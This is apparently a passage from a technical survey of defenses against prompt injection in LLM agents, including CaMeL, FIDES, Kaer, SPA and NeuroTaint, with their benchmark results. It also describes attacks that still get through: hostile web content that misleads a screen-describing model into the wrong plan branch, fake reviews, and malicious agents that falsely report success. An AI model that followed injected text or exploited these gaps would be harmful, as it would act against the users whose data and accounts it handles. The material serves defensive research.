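The planning model writes the name `address` without reading its value. A quarantined model extracts the value and must return text in the form of an email address. This requirement blocks a paragraph of instructions but not a stranger's address. CaMeL's interpreter therefore also records that `address` came from `email`, an untrusted source. A policy can then allow the message if the recipient is on a trusted list and ask the user otherwise.

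DeepMind's researchers write that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with attacks hidden in the tool results. They do not consider prompt injection fully solved, because users have to write and maintain the policies and may start approving every request out of habit.

### What a planner can learn without reading results

Hiding tool results from the planner makes it harder to repair a failed plan. Suppose the search for the director of *Doctor Strange* returns a page about the lead actor. A report that the page covers Benedict Cumberbatch and links to the film's cast and crew would help the planner revise the plan. But if the page is hostile, a model that has read it could put an attacker's instructions in the report, and the planner can change the plan. Without a report, the planner can do little more than try again or stop.

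Some tasks need information from the results even when nothing fails. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. Forwarding three emails is data independent, but completing today's tasks in a to-do app is not, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

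FIDES chooses one tool call at a time. It shows the planner trusted results and replaces untrusted ones with variable names such as `#read_emails_0`. If the planner needs to know something about a hidden result, a quarantined model can answer yes or no or choose from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer limits the influence of hostile text to one bit.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, also let numbers reach the planner. In their shopping agent, a quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner sees the number of reviews and the median scores. Prompt injection never succeeded against this agent or their agents for scheduling meetings and fixing software bugs. However, they exclude attacks that use false information, so a fake review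 could still raise a product's score.

Ordinary code can also test a hidden value and choose between steps that the planner wrote in advance. No model has to read the value, but the planner must foresee the problem. Each kind of signal leaves something out:

| Signal | Example in the *Doctor Strange* plan | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error code | Step 1: information not found | What the search found instead |
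| Yes or no | Does the page name a director? Yes | Whether the name is right |
| Typed field | Birth year: `1959` | Whose birth year it is |
| Test by ordinary code | `#E2` is less than 2016 | Whether a plausible year is correct |

### Writing the fallbacks in advance

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes steps for each situation it can anticipate, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. During the run, one model describes the screen, and another answers a yes-or-no question about the description. Software then follows the branch of the plan that matches the answer.

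These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

With an improved prompt and yes-or-no checks, the agent completed 58.3% of 60 tasks in the best of three attempts. With a generic prompt and no checks, it completed 18.3%, and errors cascaded through the plan instead of triggering a fallback. The improved prompt also contained general advice on using software, so the checks may not explain the whole gain.

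The 60 tasks appear to be those the same screen-reading model had already solved without protection. On all 339 automatically graded tasks, the protected agent completed 15.0% on the first attempt and 22.7% in the best of three attempts. The published totals imply about 18% for the unprotected agent.

The branches also create a weakness. An attacker who controls part of a web page cannot add steps, but can mislead the model that describes the screen and so send the run down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the description against the page's underlying code and against a second model's judgment, but attacks still got past both defenses. The model could also misread the screen without an attack, with the same result.

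### Repairing a plan from fixed error codes

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) directly measured the conflict between isolation and repair in *Kaer*. Kaer's planner writes a sequence of steps, and later steps receive stored outputs from earlier ones, as in a placeholder plan. However, each step goes to an agent that has its own language model and may use several tools.

When a step fails, the agent chooses one or more reason codes from a fixed list, such as "information not found" or "input lacks required datum". The planner receives these codes along with the original request, the plan and a record of earlier repairs. It can make only seven kinds of edit, such as repeating a step, rewriting its instructions or adding a new one. The failed agent also writes a detailed progress report, which the software hides from the planner and returns only to that agent if the step runs again.

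Mallick and colleagues compared this design with a version whose planner reads free-text failure reports, and with Magentic-One, an undefended system whose planner reads every reply. They used 14 tasks with obstacles that a plan could not anticipate. Each cell shows the share of ordinary runs completed, then the share of attacks blocked.

| Model | Fixed codes | Free-text failure reports | Planner reads every reply |
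|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.3% / 92.3% | 74.3% / 75.7% | 91.4% / 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.7% / 88.0% | 60.0% / 76.3% | 78.6% / 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.4% / 79.9% | 51.4% / 72.3% | 84.3% / 50.1% |

Across the three models, the fixed-code version completed 120 of 210 ordinary runs, the free-text version 130, and Magentic-One 178. Restricting the failure reports seems to have reduced completions only slightly. Magentic-One differs from Kaer in several ways, but much of its lead probably comes from reading the output of steps that reported success.

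Some of Kaer's failures can be traced to hiding tool results from the planner. With both GPT-5.6 models, Kaer solved the same 8 of the 14 tasks. Most of the other six depended on something an agent learned during the run, such as where some data was stored, which the codes that agents report could not convey. The agents sometimes reported the same code repeatedly until Kaer reached its repair limit. In a task about customer complaints, the first plan omitted a necessary source, but every step reported success, so Kaer never re-planned.

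In an extended version, a language model reads each output that an agent reports as successful, then either accepts it or sends the planner one or more of the usual codes. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, this check raised the number of completed runs from 29 to 38 out of 70, while the GPT-5.6 models did about as well as before. Against a malicious agent that always reported success, the GPT-5.6 models blocked 96.8% of attacks, up from about 87%.

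Hostile text could still make this check give the wrong answer, but it could not pass a message to the planner. The worst outcomes are a wrongly accepted result and a misleading code, and a malicious agent could already cause both.

### Where a value came from and whether it is true

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) rule out repair. Their system plans once per request and stops if a tool fails, a field is missing or a value has the wrong form. They argue that a planner that received feedback could keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed.

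Before any tool runs, SPA tracks the provenance of each variable in the plan and labels the variable by how much the system trusts its source. A value that combines several sources gets the label of the least trusted one, and a summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted. If an untrusted value determines whether a payment step runs, SPA treats the payment as untrusted too. SPA rejects any plan that would pass untrusted input to a tool that requires trusted input.

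Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-5.4 nano. Without the source checks, SPA completed 53.0% of the tasks, and 0.4% of the attacks succeeded. The source checks stopped all the attacks but reduced task completion to 29.0%. The checks ended about 53% of runs, typically because the plan used a tool's untrusted output as input to a more sensitive tool. Placeholder variables exist to pass one tool's output to another, so strict source checks especially reduce task completion for plans that use them.

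FIDES is more flexible because its planner can see trusted results and its policies can accept restricted answers drawn from untrusted results. With suitable policies, it also stopped every AgentDojo attack. With its policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a plain step-by-step agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policies switched off, it completed 6.3% fewer.

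None of these source checks test whether a value is true. Suppose a trusted film database wrongly lists Sam Raimi as the director of *Doctor Strange*, while an anonymous web page correctly names Scott Derrickson. A source check would accept Raimi and might block Derrickson. To catch the mistake, the agent would need a validation check against independent evidence.

Provenance can help with repair by showing which later results depended on a bad one. In a placeholder plan, the dependency graph already records most of these dependencies. It is less precise for language-model tools, which may rewrite part of their input and ignore the rest.

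*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for such links in an agent's logs after the run. It compares meanings as well as exact words. If it finds no matching content, it removes or alters the source and tests whether the agent would still have made the same tool call. On 400 test scenarios that Cai and colleagues built, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. After the *Doctor Strange* run, a system like this could identify the search behind the answer of 57, and any email that repeated that answer, but only once someone had discovered that Raimi was the wrong director.
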